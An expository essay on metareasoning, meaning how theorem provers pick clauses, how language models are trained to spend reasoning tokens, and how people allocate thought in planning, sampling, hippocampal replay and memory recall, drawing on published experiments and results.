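The leading provers for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", prove a conjecture by assuming it is false and deriving a contradiction from that assumption and the axioms. They store everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "if it is raining, the dam breaks" becomes "it isn't raining, or the dam breaks". The basic inference rule, resolution, applies when one clause contains an alternative and another contains its negation. It drops that pair and joins the remaining alternatives into a new clause. From "it is raining" and "it isn't raining, or the dam breaks", it derives "the dam breaks".

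Bonacina (2022), in *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation*, traces the main procedure of most such provers to Otter, a program from the Argonne National Laboratory. The procedure keeps a list of waiting clauses, which at first contains everything, and a list of processed clauses. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the waiting clauses. This is the given clause.
2. Combine it with the processed clauses in every way the rules allow.
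3. Add the results to the waiting list and move the given clause to the processed list.

The program stops when it derives a contradiction, when no clauses are waiting, or when it runs out of time or memory.

Suppose a prover has to prove that Cherniak's dam will break. It has three axioms, one of them about a neighbor's umbrella, and the assumption that the dam won't break. If it always picks the oldest waiting clause, it needs six rounds.

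| Round | Given clause | What the program derives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is raining | Nothing |
| 2 | It isn't raining, or the neighbor takes an umbrella | The neighbor takes an umbrella |
| 3 | It isn't raining, or the dam breaks | The dam breaks |
| 4 | The dam doesn't break | It isn't raining |
| 5 | The neighbor takes an umbrella | Nothing |
| 6 | The dam breaks | A contradiction |

Rounds 2 and 5 contributed nothing to the proof. On real problems the waste is much greater, because the number of waiting clauses grows roughly with the square of the number processed. Schulz and Möhrmann, in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, report about 30 million waiting clauses after five minutes. Suda (2025) points out in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* that a perfect rule, one that picks only clauses that end up in the proof, must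 be intractable to compute, since it would leave almost nothing to search for.

### Picking by age and by size

Provers traditionally pick either the oldest waiting clause or the smallest, meaning the one with the fewest symbols. Rawson and Reger (2019), in *Old or Heavy?*, explain that provers pick small clauses because these seem closer to a contradiction, which is a clause with no symbols. Small clauses also tend to be more general and to have fewer consequences, so they add less to the waiting list.

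Picking the oldest clause keeps the search from going in the wrong direction forever. A prover is complete if it eventually derives a contradiction from any inconsistent set of clauses. This requires strong enough rules of inference and a search that doesn't postpone a necessary step indefinitely. Suppose the axioms also say that 0 is a number and that if n is a number, so is n + 1. A program that always picked the newest clause could keep deriving that 1, 2, 3 and so on are numbers, and never return to the clauses about the dam.

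*Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) notes that if a theorem prover occasionally picks the oldest clause, each clause gets picked within finitely many rounds. If the prover does this once every eleven rounds, a clause with 1,000 older ones ahead of it waits at most about 11,000 rounds, whatever rule the prover uses for the other ten. Picking by size alone can also reach every clause eventually, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many clauses up to any given size and the prover can discard duplicates. But the prover may not reach a long clause that the proof needs until long after its deadline.

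Schulz and Möhrmann tested these rules in the prover E on 13,774 problems, with five minutes for each.

| Rule for picking | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | 4,930 (35.8%) |
| Smallest first | 5,340 (38.8%) |
| Ten by size for each one by age | 7,385 (53.6%) |
| A mixture of five rules, tuned by artificial evolution | 8,423 (61.2%) |

Picking by age alone solved some problems that picking by size alone didn't, and 6,329 problems were solved by at least one of the two rules. The simple mixture of the two solved over a thousand more in a single search. Schulz and Möhrmann also report that the program found about 80 percent of its proofs within the first second, whichever rule it used. A prover's performance profile therefore rises steeply and then flattens, which is a reason to stop early and try something else.

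The best mixture depends on the problem. Rawson and Reger tried 29 ratios of age to size in another prover, Vampire, on 7,947 problems that at least one ratio could solve in a second. With the best single ratio, one pick by age for every five by size, Vampire solved 92 percent of them. With a ratio of 1 to 1,024 it solved only 73 percent, but these included 23 problems that it solved with no other ratio. Vampire therefore usually runs a portfolio of strategies, and may try ten or more in half a minute. According to Rawson and Reger, it often uses incomplete strategies, because they are sometimes faster. These strategies don't guarantee that Vampire will eventually find a proof, but that guarantee matters little when the deadline is half a minute.

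### Working from the question

Age and size don't depend on what the program is trying to prove. In the 1960s Larry Wos introduced the set-of-support strategy, which takes the goal into account by forbidding the program from combining two axioms. If the axioms are consistent, no contradiction follows from them alone, so every proof has to use the assumption that the conjecture is false. The program therefore starts with the axioms already on the processed list and only that assumption waiting to be processed.

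With this restriction, the proof about the dam takes two rounds instead of six, and the program infers nothing about the umbrella. It combines "the dam doesn't break" with the axiom about the dam to get "it isn't raining", which contradicts the axiom that it is raining.

The strategy is complete only if the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, every conjecture follows from them, but the program might never find a proof because it isn't allowed to combine axioms with each other. Bonacina adds that concentrating on the conjecture doesn't help with every problem. Vampire has a milder option that gives extra weight to the symbols in clauses unrelated to the conjecture, so the program usually selects those clauses later.

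The philosopher John Pollock went further with a program called OSCAR, which also reasons from questions. As Pollock explains in *Natural Deduction*, an interest-driven reasoner keeps a list of conclusions, which begins with its premises, and a list of interests, which begins with what it has to prove. It reasons forward from the conclusions and backward from the interests until the two meet.

Suppose a theorem prover has the premises that the dam will break if it rains and that the house will flood if the dam breaks. It has to prove that if it rains, the dam will break and the house will flood.

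1. To prove something of the form "if p then q", it supposes p and becomes interested in q. It therefore supposes that it is raining and takes an interest in "the dam will break and the house will flood".
2. To prove an "and", it becomes interested in each part separately.
3. Reasoning forward from the supposition, it concludes that the dam will break, and then that the house will flood.
4. Both conclusions match interests, so it joins them with "and", drops the supposition and has its proof.

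OSCAR applies the rule that joins two claims with "and" only when reasoning backward from an interest, a conclusion it is trying to establish. It therefore doesn't derive "it is raining and it is raining" unless it needs that conclusion. The rule for "or" works the same way, so OSCAR doesn't derive "it is raining or Napoleon was Spanish" without a need for it either. Harman advised people to avoid such clutter. OSCAR avoids it without having to label each item irrelevant, unlike the robot R2D1 in Dennett's fable.

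But OSCAR follows only part of Harman's advice. Its forward rules apply to any conclusion, whether or not it is interesting, so if OSCAR had the premise about the neighbor's umbrella, it could still conclude that the neighbor will take one. Dividing the rules into forward and backward ones removes many useless inferences but doesn't set the order of the rest. Conclusions and interests wait in a single queue, and the designer has to decide which should come first.

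Pollock reports a contest between OSCAR and Otter on 212 problems selected by Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of the standard problem library TPTP. OSCAR was 40 times faster on average. It also proved 16 theorems that Otter couldn't, while Otter proved three that OSCAR couldn't. This was a preliminary result against only one other prover, and it didn't change the field much. More than twenty years later, according to Rawson and Reger, the most successful provers for first-order logic still used the given-clause loop.

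### Learning which clause to pick

Researchers can also train a neural network to pick clauses. Suda had Vampire attempt 15,000 problems and recorded each successful search. The network was then trained to score the clauses waiting at each point in a search, giving higher scores to those that later appeared in the proof. The improved prover solved more problems, which provided more proofs to learn from.

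With about ten seconds per problem, the trained prover solved 20 percent more problems outside the training set than Vampire's default strategy. On problems that both could solve, it needed 5.5 times fewer picks on average. The metareasoning was worthwhile here even though the network used more than a third of the prover's computing budget.

The network scores each clause only once during the search. This keeps the waiting list quick to sort, but the prover can't plan to use one clause only after finding another. Hay and colleagues' example with three options showed that scoring options separately can put computations in the wrong order. The prover also picks every clause by its score, so it loses the guarantee that comes from occasionally picking the oldest one.

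*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) tested the method on problems from three libraries of formal mathematics, allowing about twelve seconds per problem. None of the problems in the table were in the training sets.

| Source of problems | Test problems | Default rule solved | Trained network solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 |
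| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 |

But a network trained on one library usually did worse on the others than the default rule. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with the way each library's problems are written, rather than to search for proofs in general. A network trained on all three libraries and TPTP together did nearly as well on each as a specialized one, but training it took 17 days.

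The gains were also smaller when Vampire could run many strategies in turn. Adding trained strategies to a large portfolio raised the number of TPTP problems solved by 12.2 percent with about twelve seconds per problem, but by only 4.1 percent with much more time. A varied portfolio already solves many of the problems that a single strategy would need good guidance to solve.

In another test, researchers removed restrictions that normally prevent Vampire from making many unnecessary inferences. With its default rule for picking clauses, Vampire then solved 40.4 percent of TPTP problems, down from 55.3 percent. With a trained network picking the clauses, it solved 61.3 percent. A program that chooses well can therefore handle having more inferences available.

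### Putting a price on written reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It often answers hard questions more accurately if it first writes out some reasoning, but every token takes computing time. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the idea of the value of computation to train models to reason only when it helps. They scored each piece of reasoning with

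reward = log P(correct answer given question and reasoning) − log P(correct answer given question) − γ log(number of tokens).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The last term is a penalty weighted by γ, which is set to 0.1.

Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the penalty for length is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, so the reward is about 0.93. If the 100 tokens instead raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the gain would be only about 0.12 and the reward would be about −0.34.

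The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds the same penalty as going from 100 to 200. De Sabbata and colleagues found that a fixed penalty per token also worked adequately, but the logarithm balanced gain and penalty better when lengths varied a lot. Actual compute use doesn't level off like this, so the formula penalizes very long reasoning too little.

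The reward also differs from the value of a computation because it scores reasoning after the fact, using a correct answer that only the trainer knows. When the trained model answers a question, it follows learned habits about how much to write and doesn't calculate any values. These habits are closer to the policies that researchers train on metalevel decision problems.

For each training question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept the one with the highest reward among those that led to the correct answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. The questions covered grade-school science, common sense, mathematical word problems and logical deduction. The researchers compared this method with STaR, a similar method that selects reasoning only by whether it leads to the correct answer.

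| Model | STaR: accuracy | STaR: tokens | Reward with cost: accuracy | Reward with cost: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 157 | 64.7% | 123 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.9% | 120 | 64.4% | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 157 | 60.5% | 114 |

The models generated 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens than with STaR, and about 36 percent fewer than when they were only shown examples of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same or better. The savings were largest where reasoning was least necessary. On questions that Phi-2 could answer without any reasoning, Mistral wrote 32 tokens instead of the 98 it wrote with STaR, while on the others it wrote 125 instead of 149. On a general knowledge test outside the training material, De Sabbata and colleagues found savings of 29 to 55 percent, with accuracy ranging from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

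### Varying the length of reasoning

These were small models that wrote about a paragraph per question. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length now often write thousands of tokens, so researchers can save more tokens and have tried several ways to do it.

One approach is to have the model choose how much to reason before it starts. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response with a token that selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. Each mode had a strict length limit, and the reward made each mode worthwhile for a different range of lengths. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. Answers with no reasoning or short reasoning were more accurate than those with long reasoning, so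 the model seems to have saved long reasoning for harder problems.

Whether saving 1,985 tokens is worth losing 1.4 percentage points of accuracy depends on the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth $1, the lost accuracy costs 1.4 cents per question, so the trade is worthwhile only if 1,000 tokens cost more than about 0.7 cents. If a correct answer is worth $100, 1,000 tokens would have to cost more than about 70 cents. A model can often estimate how hard a question is but not how much depends on the answer. Some companies let users set a level of effort, such as low, medium or high, so a user who knows the stakes can make part of the metalevel choice.

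Training can also use an estimate of the best reasoning length for each problem. *SmartThinker* (2026) has the model attempt a problem several times, estimates the length at which it is most accurate, and rewards it for learning to shorten correct attempts that exceed that length. The method limits the length penalty so that training doesn't treat a long correct answer like a wrong one. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) also protects long correct reasoning, and warns that favoring brevity too strongly may make models worse at complex tasks.

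*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that the length of a model's reasoning affects accuracy mainly on questions the model can solve some of the time. This fits the theory, because more reasoning has no value on a question the model would get right anyway, or on one too hard for it to solve however long it continued. The paper's training method compares several answers to each question to determine whether longer or shorter reasoning would help, and rewards length accordingly. The method cut reasoning by 37 percent and raised accuracy on the first attempt by up to 4 percent.

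*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines simple questions, on which reasoning models often wrote hundreds of tokens for no gain, with problems on which too little reasoning leads to mistakes. It tests for both faults because measuring only accuracy would miss wasted reasoning, and measuring only length would reward a model for giving up. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two parts, so a model with 0.9 on one part and 0.1 on the other gets only 0.18. In the paper's 2025 tests, no model did well on both parts.

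### One budget for many questions

Training models on how long to reason mostly concerns one question at a time. An agent with several questions also has to decide which ones to work on, and it may be better off skipping a low-value question even if it could solve it. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a 15-point exam question with 2,000 tokens, and a 90 percent chance of solving a 2-point question with 1,000. The 15-point question yields an average of 4.5 points per thousand tokens and the 2-point question yields 1.8, so a model that might run out of tokens should start with the 15-point one, even if it appears later in the exam.

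In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams like this, each with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, point values and one shared budget of tokens. The models saw all the questions at once and could skip them or answer them in any order. The researchers measured how strongly the models' choices correlated with a question's position and point value (0 means no correlation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one).

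| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work with position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens spent with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, used fewer tokens on later ones and almost ignored how many points each question was worth. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only about eight on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on fewer than five. The models used somewhat more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened in longer exams. Fan and colleagues think the models kept working on hard questions because they got stuck, not because they had decided in advance to give them more effort.

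When told to plan how they would use their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favor valuable questions. The same dependence on position appeared in exams about computer code. The tests didn't include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

### Choosing among lines of work

Even with a single question, a language model has to choose an approach. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* cites a finding that models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, and that this lowers accuracy by nearly 20 percent. Reasoning for longer doesn't help much if the model uses the extra tokens to pursue the same bad idea.

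Systems that use many model calls on one problem can treat this choice as a separate task. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, describe a system from Meta in which a controller directs workers. Each worker is either a single call to a language model or an agent that writes and runs code. Suppose the workers have produced a promising proof that depends on an unverified lemma. The controller could have a worker prove the lemma, have another check the rest of the argument, or abandon the approach. It decides in four stages:

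1. It updates a short account of what the workers have established so far.
2. It proposes several things to do next. The instructions for this stage leave out the remaining budget, so that expensive but promising ideas can still come up.
3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results they should see, or it stops and submits an answer.

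The controller's own calls count against the same budget as the workers'. A simpler controller, tested for comparison, had the same workers and budget but chose each action in one step, using the whole history. On a benchmark that requires rebuilding computer programs, the four-stage controller scored 71.5 percent with GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7 percent for the simpler controller and 58.0 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With Claude Opus 4.8, its lead was smaller, at 67.2 percent against 65.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. On three other benchmarks, covering proofs, abstract puzzles and long chains of reasoning, the four-stage controller beat the simpler one by 3.6 to 4.2 points, averaged over three models.

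The four-stage controller kept improving as its budget grew, while the simpler one leveled off. With a small budget, the extra deliberation could make results worse, as one would expect when metareasoning uses resources that the problem needs. Both controllers had the same limit on calls, but calls vary in length, so the two may have used different amounts of computing.

Dahal and colleagues also recorded which results each worker had built on. With the four stages, workers reused earlier results more often, and in most settings more runs produced a correct answer at some point. But the controller didn't always submit that answer, and the gains in choosing the final answer were uneven. A system can therefore divide its effort well and still fail to select the right answer from those it has produced.

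In the third stage, the model judges in words which proposal is worth the computation it requires. The system doesn't calculate the value of each computation, and nobody trained it to estimate that value. Fan and colleagues' exams give some reason to doubt that models make such judgments well. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging the proposals, because the four-stage controller also used notes and stored results differently.

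## Whether people spend thought as the theory says

A researcher can count every inference a theorem prover makes, but a person's thinking is mostly hidden. Often only the final choice is visible, and many ways of thinking could have led to it. Psychologists therefore either design tasks that reveal some of the thinking, or calculate what good thinking would look like and check for its effects.

Resource-rational analysis explains thought as the best use of limited cognitive resources. It has four steps:

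1. Specify the task and what each result is worth.
2. List the mental operations people can use and what each one costs.
3. Derive the best policy, often by solving a metalevel decision problem.
4. Compare the policy with what people do. If they differ, reconsider the first two steps.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define the best strategy for a brain B as

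h* = argmaxₕ E[u(result) − cost(h)],

where h ranges over the strategies that B can carry out, and E averages over the situations the person faces. This is close to bounded optimality, with a brain in place of the machine.

### Planning by clicking

*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a task that makes planning visible, and in 2022 the psychologist Frederick Callaway and others reported four experiments with it. In the first, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web. Each of 16 circles hid −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability, and the spider would pass through three of them. People could click on a circle to see its points, but then had to wait three seconds to click again. They could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The web had eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks,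 so the clicks give much more information about someone's planning than the route does.

The task tests what people consider, in what order, and when they stop. Suppose the best route so far is worth 15 points, and its closest rival has 10 points and one hidden circle. Clicking the circle changes the choice only if it hides 10 points. The probability of that is 1/4 and the gain would be 5 points, so the click is worth 1.25 points before subtracting the points deducted for clicking. If the rival had only 5 points, it could at best tie, and the click would be worth nothing.

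People earned 0.92 points less per round than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. About 82 percent of their clicks were on a route that looked best at the time, compared with 52 percent for random clicking. The best policy clicks on such a route 75 to 100 percent of the time, and less often when the fee per click is low, because it can then search more widely for an exceptional route. As this predicts, people who clicked more put a smaller share of their clicks on the best-looking route. People also tended to stop clicking when one route was well ahead of the next best, but they were much less sensitive to the size of the lead than the best policy.

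The researchers compared the optimal model with 48 simpler ones, which combined three search orders with shortcuts such as stopping at a good enough route or abandoning a route after a large loss. They fitted each model to some of each person's rounds and tested it on the rest. The optimal model predicted the clicks best overall, but it was best for only 45 of the 95 people. For 41 others, the best model was some version of the rule "explore whichever route looks best". That rule earns nearly as much as the optimal policy in this web, so the first experiment didn't clearly distinguish the two.

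The next two experiments changed where the large gains and losses could be. In the second, with 298 people, the web had four separate routes of five steps each. The best policy was to check the start of every route if large values could occur only at the first step, and to follow one route to its end before trying another if they could occur only at the last. People roughly followed the best policy in both cases. In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any circle. When values grew larger toward the end of each route, people tended to start at the end and work backward.

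But they had a habit of planning forward that the optimal model lacked. In the third experiment, when every circle had the same range of values, 92 percent of people's clicks were on circles that directly followed the start or a revealed circle, compared with 76 percent for the best policy. The habit lowered their earnings only slightly, because planning strictly forward earns almost as much as the best policy in that web. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips and typed in the names of towns to see hotel prices. A simple forward-searching rule predicted their behavior better than the optimal model did, but not after the researchers added a bias toward planning forward to all the models.

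The optimal model beat the simpler rules in seven of the eight conditions across the four experiments, with the forward bias added where people were free to search in any order. The myopic policy, which values each click as if it were the last, generally did badly at both earning points and predicting people's behavior. Unlike someone planning a career, though, participants could see every revealed value on the screen, so they didn't have to remember the values, and they practiced with immediate feedback.

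### Deciding from one or two samples

People often seem to decide after imagining only one or two possibilities. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer is close to the best statistical prediction, but individual answers vary as if each person had thought of only a few cakes. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued that judging from a few cases is different in kind from weighing all the possibilities.

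In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked when such brief thinking would be the best policy. In their simplest model, a person chooses between two acts, and the better one turns out right with probability p. The person imagines some outcomes, each of which favors the better act with probability p, and chooses the act that most of them favor. The table assumes that p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, that imagining an outcome takes one second, and that a right choice gains a point and a wrong one loses one.

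| Outcomes imagined | Choices that are right | Points per minute if acting takes 6 seconds | Points per minute if acting takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 2.67 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 2.34 | 1.03 |

Even someone who knew p exactly would be right only 75 percent of the time, so the first imagined outcome provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues found that, with these payoffs, it is best to imagine only one outcome if acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining one. Letting the person stop early when the imagined outcomes agreed barely changed the best number to imagine.

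Vul and colleagues tested their calculation about when to stop sampling only against existing data, from 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. If one option pays 70 percent of the time, always choosing it is right 70 percent of the time. Many people choose it only about 70 percent of the time, as they would if they based each decision on a single sample, and so are right 58 percent of the time. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples would explain the choices in each study, and the number was higher in studies where more money was at stake (correlation 0.61, 95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

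People seem to think more when it matters more, but the reanalysis doesn't show that they think the best amount, and the studies also differed in other ways. The explanation is also a little strained for this task, because someone who has noticed that one option pays more often can just keep choosing it, which takes no more thought than switching.

### Which memories to replay

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, has cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these cells often fire in sequence, as if it were running along a path in its head. Neuroscientists call this replay. In 2018 Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed a rule for which remembered step an animal should replay next. Replaying a step updates the animal's estimate of what an action is worth, and the value of doing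 so is

gain × need.

Gain is the extra reward the update would bring the animal on each visit to a place. Need is the number of visits it expects to make, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a rat at a junction expects 5 units of food from going left and 2 from going right, and replaying a memory would raise the second estimate to 9. The rat would switch to the right and gain 4 per visit, so if its need is 3, the replay is worth 12. If the replay raised the estimate only to 4, the rat would still go left and the replay would be worth nothing. Under the formula for the value of a computation, a computation that wouldn't change the choice is also worth nothing.

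The rule is about what to consider and in what order. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the steps that led to it, so replay should run backward from the reward. Before a run, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay should run forward. Mattar and Daw compared simulations with published recordings from rats. In one set of recordings, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run and 395 of 464 backward ones came after it. In another, a larger reward led to more backward replay and removing the reward led to less, while forward replay hardly changed.

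A simpler rule, which replays whatever was surprising, would predict more replay after both kinds of change. The rule based on gain predicts the difference, because learning that the only available route has become worse doesn't help the rat choose. Learning that a route has become worse is useful when there is an alternative. For example, rats that had been shocked at the end of a track later replayed the path to that end and then stayed away from it. The model also has to include need, because without it the simulated updates spread out from a surprise instead of following a path.

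The simulations matched the general pattern of these results without fitted parameters, but as a result there is no measure of how much better the rule predicts replay than its rivals do. An animal couldn't follow the rule exactly, because it would have to know what an update would show before doing it. Mattar and Daw offer the rule as an account of which memories are best to replay, and leave open how a brain might find them. The rule also values updates by their immediate benefit, and a similar myopic rule poorly predicted what people clicked on in the web.

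### When to give up on a memory

In *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) asked whether people decide how long to keep trying to recall something, such as a name, based on how close they feel to recalling it. In their model, progress toward recalling the name builds up at a rate that depends on the strength of the memory, plus random noise. The person recalls the name when progress reaches a threshold. The person can't observe the memory's strength directly, so they estimate it from their progress so far and give up when the chance of success no longer justifies the time.

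The model predicts that people should recall stronger memories faster, but take longer to give up when they fail to recall them. People soon see that they are unlikely to recall a very weak memory, but they make just enough progress on a middling one to keep trying.

In the first experiment, people saw 40 pictures, each paired with a word, for two seconds per pair. Two rounds of tests then measured how well they knew each word. In the final round, they earned three cents for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and could skip a picture without penalty. They also earned a tenth of a cent for every second left on a 15-second timer. The analysis covered 506 people. They recalled words they had got right in both earlier tests about a second faster than words they had missed in both. When they skipped a picture, they took about 0.4 seconds longer if they had got its word right in both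 tests than if they had missed it in both. The tests came before the final round, so the longer search can't be what made those memories seem strong.

For comparison, Callaway and colleagues built a model that recalls words in the same way but gives up at random times. No setting of its parameters made it slower to skip stronger memories. The optimal model also fitted the responses and their timing better overall, but it predicted more recall than people showed.

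| Earlier tests answered correctly | People recalled | Optimal model | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| One | 55.9% | 66.8% | 51.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 97.4% | 93.4% |

The model with random stopping was closer in all three rows. A right answer paid three times as much in the final round as in the tests, and people may not have increased their effort as much as the optimal model does.

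The second experiment tested what people try to remember as well as when they switch. The 501 people in the analysis could recall the word for either of two pictures, but could see only one picture at a time. They spent more time on the picture whose word they knew better, and left a picture sooner when they knew the other one's word well. They rarely looked for long at the picture whose word they knew less well. The optimal model predicted all this, although it began to favor the stronger memory earlier in each trial than people did.

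Random stopping is a weak baseline. These experiments show that people track how a search is going and act on it, but a rough rule, such as giving up after two seconds without progress, might explain much of the same behavior.

### Choosing the costs afterwards

The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can decide after seeing the results which mental operations to assume and how much time or effort each takes. The researcher can explain why people stop thinking early by assuming that thinking takes a lot of effort, and why they continue by assuming that it takes little. With enough of this freedom, almost any behavior is the best policy under some set of assumptions. Halpern and Pass's explanation of cooperation had the same weakness.

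People give too much weight to extreme events, such as accidents, because these come to mind easily. Psychologists usually regard this as a bias, but *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that it may be a rational use of limited time. If someone can imagine only a few outcomes, it makes some sense to favor the ones that matter most. But if people had neglected extreme events instead, a researcher could have called that rational too, on the grounds that rare events take too much effort to imagine.

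In the planning experiments, people planned forward more than they should have, and the researchers suggested that considering steps out of order takes extra mental effort. The list of operations is also open to dispute. In the recall model, Callaway and colleagues assume for simplicity that people observe their progress directly, but they note that psychologists disagree about what people monitor. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* instead takes its operations from older psychological theories of memory and does not claim that they are optimal.

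One reply is that a single cost has to explain many things at once. In the planning task, the optimal model had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, which it used to predict which circle people would click next, when they would stop, and how both would change with the web. The simpler rules had between three and nine adjustable numbers. Testing on new rounds also penalizes models that fit by luck, though researchers can still choose operations that suit the task.

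Changing the environment is a stronger test. A researcher who assumed that some kinds of thinking take more effort just to explain why people check the start of every route would have trouble explaining why they go straight to the end of one when the large rewards move there. The idea that looking ahead out of order is possible but takes extra effort also passed a test of this sort. It predicts that people will do it when it is valuable enough. In the road-trip experiment, people did it in only 7 percent of their searches, but they did it more often when its value was higher according to the model.

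Researchers can also set a model's parameters before testing it. Callaway and colleagues predicted behavior in their second experiment mostly with values fitted in the first, but they still had to set a penalty for switching between pictures and refit the time people take to see a picture and press a key. Ma, Popov and Zhang (2026) go further in their model of how people commit things to memory. They take the limits on memory from earlier studies and derive the best way to respond to rewards, without fitting the model to the data it is meant to explain. They conclude that people actively divide limited resources among items to earn as much as possible overall.

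Their conclusion would explain an odd fact about memory. People remember high-paying items better than low-paying ones in the same list, but they recall about as much from a list where every item pays badly as from one where every item pays well. A person with a fixed amount of effort to divide among the items has no reason to divide it differently when every payment rises by the same factor. If valuable items were simply more memorable, people should recall more from the high-paying list.

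None of these replies shows that people spend thought optimally, and some evidence suggests they don't. Skirzyński and colleagues used a computer to find good strategies for planning tasks and turned the strategies into flowcharts. In three large experiments, people who received the flowcharts planned significantly better. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than practice with feedback on people's choices. The participants could carry out the better strategies but hadn't been using them. One could still call their original planning rational by taking into account the effort of discovering a strategy, but one would then have to measure that effort separately.
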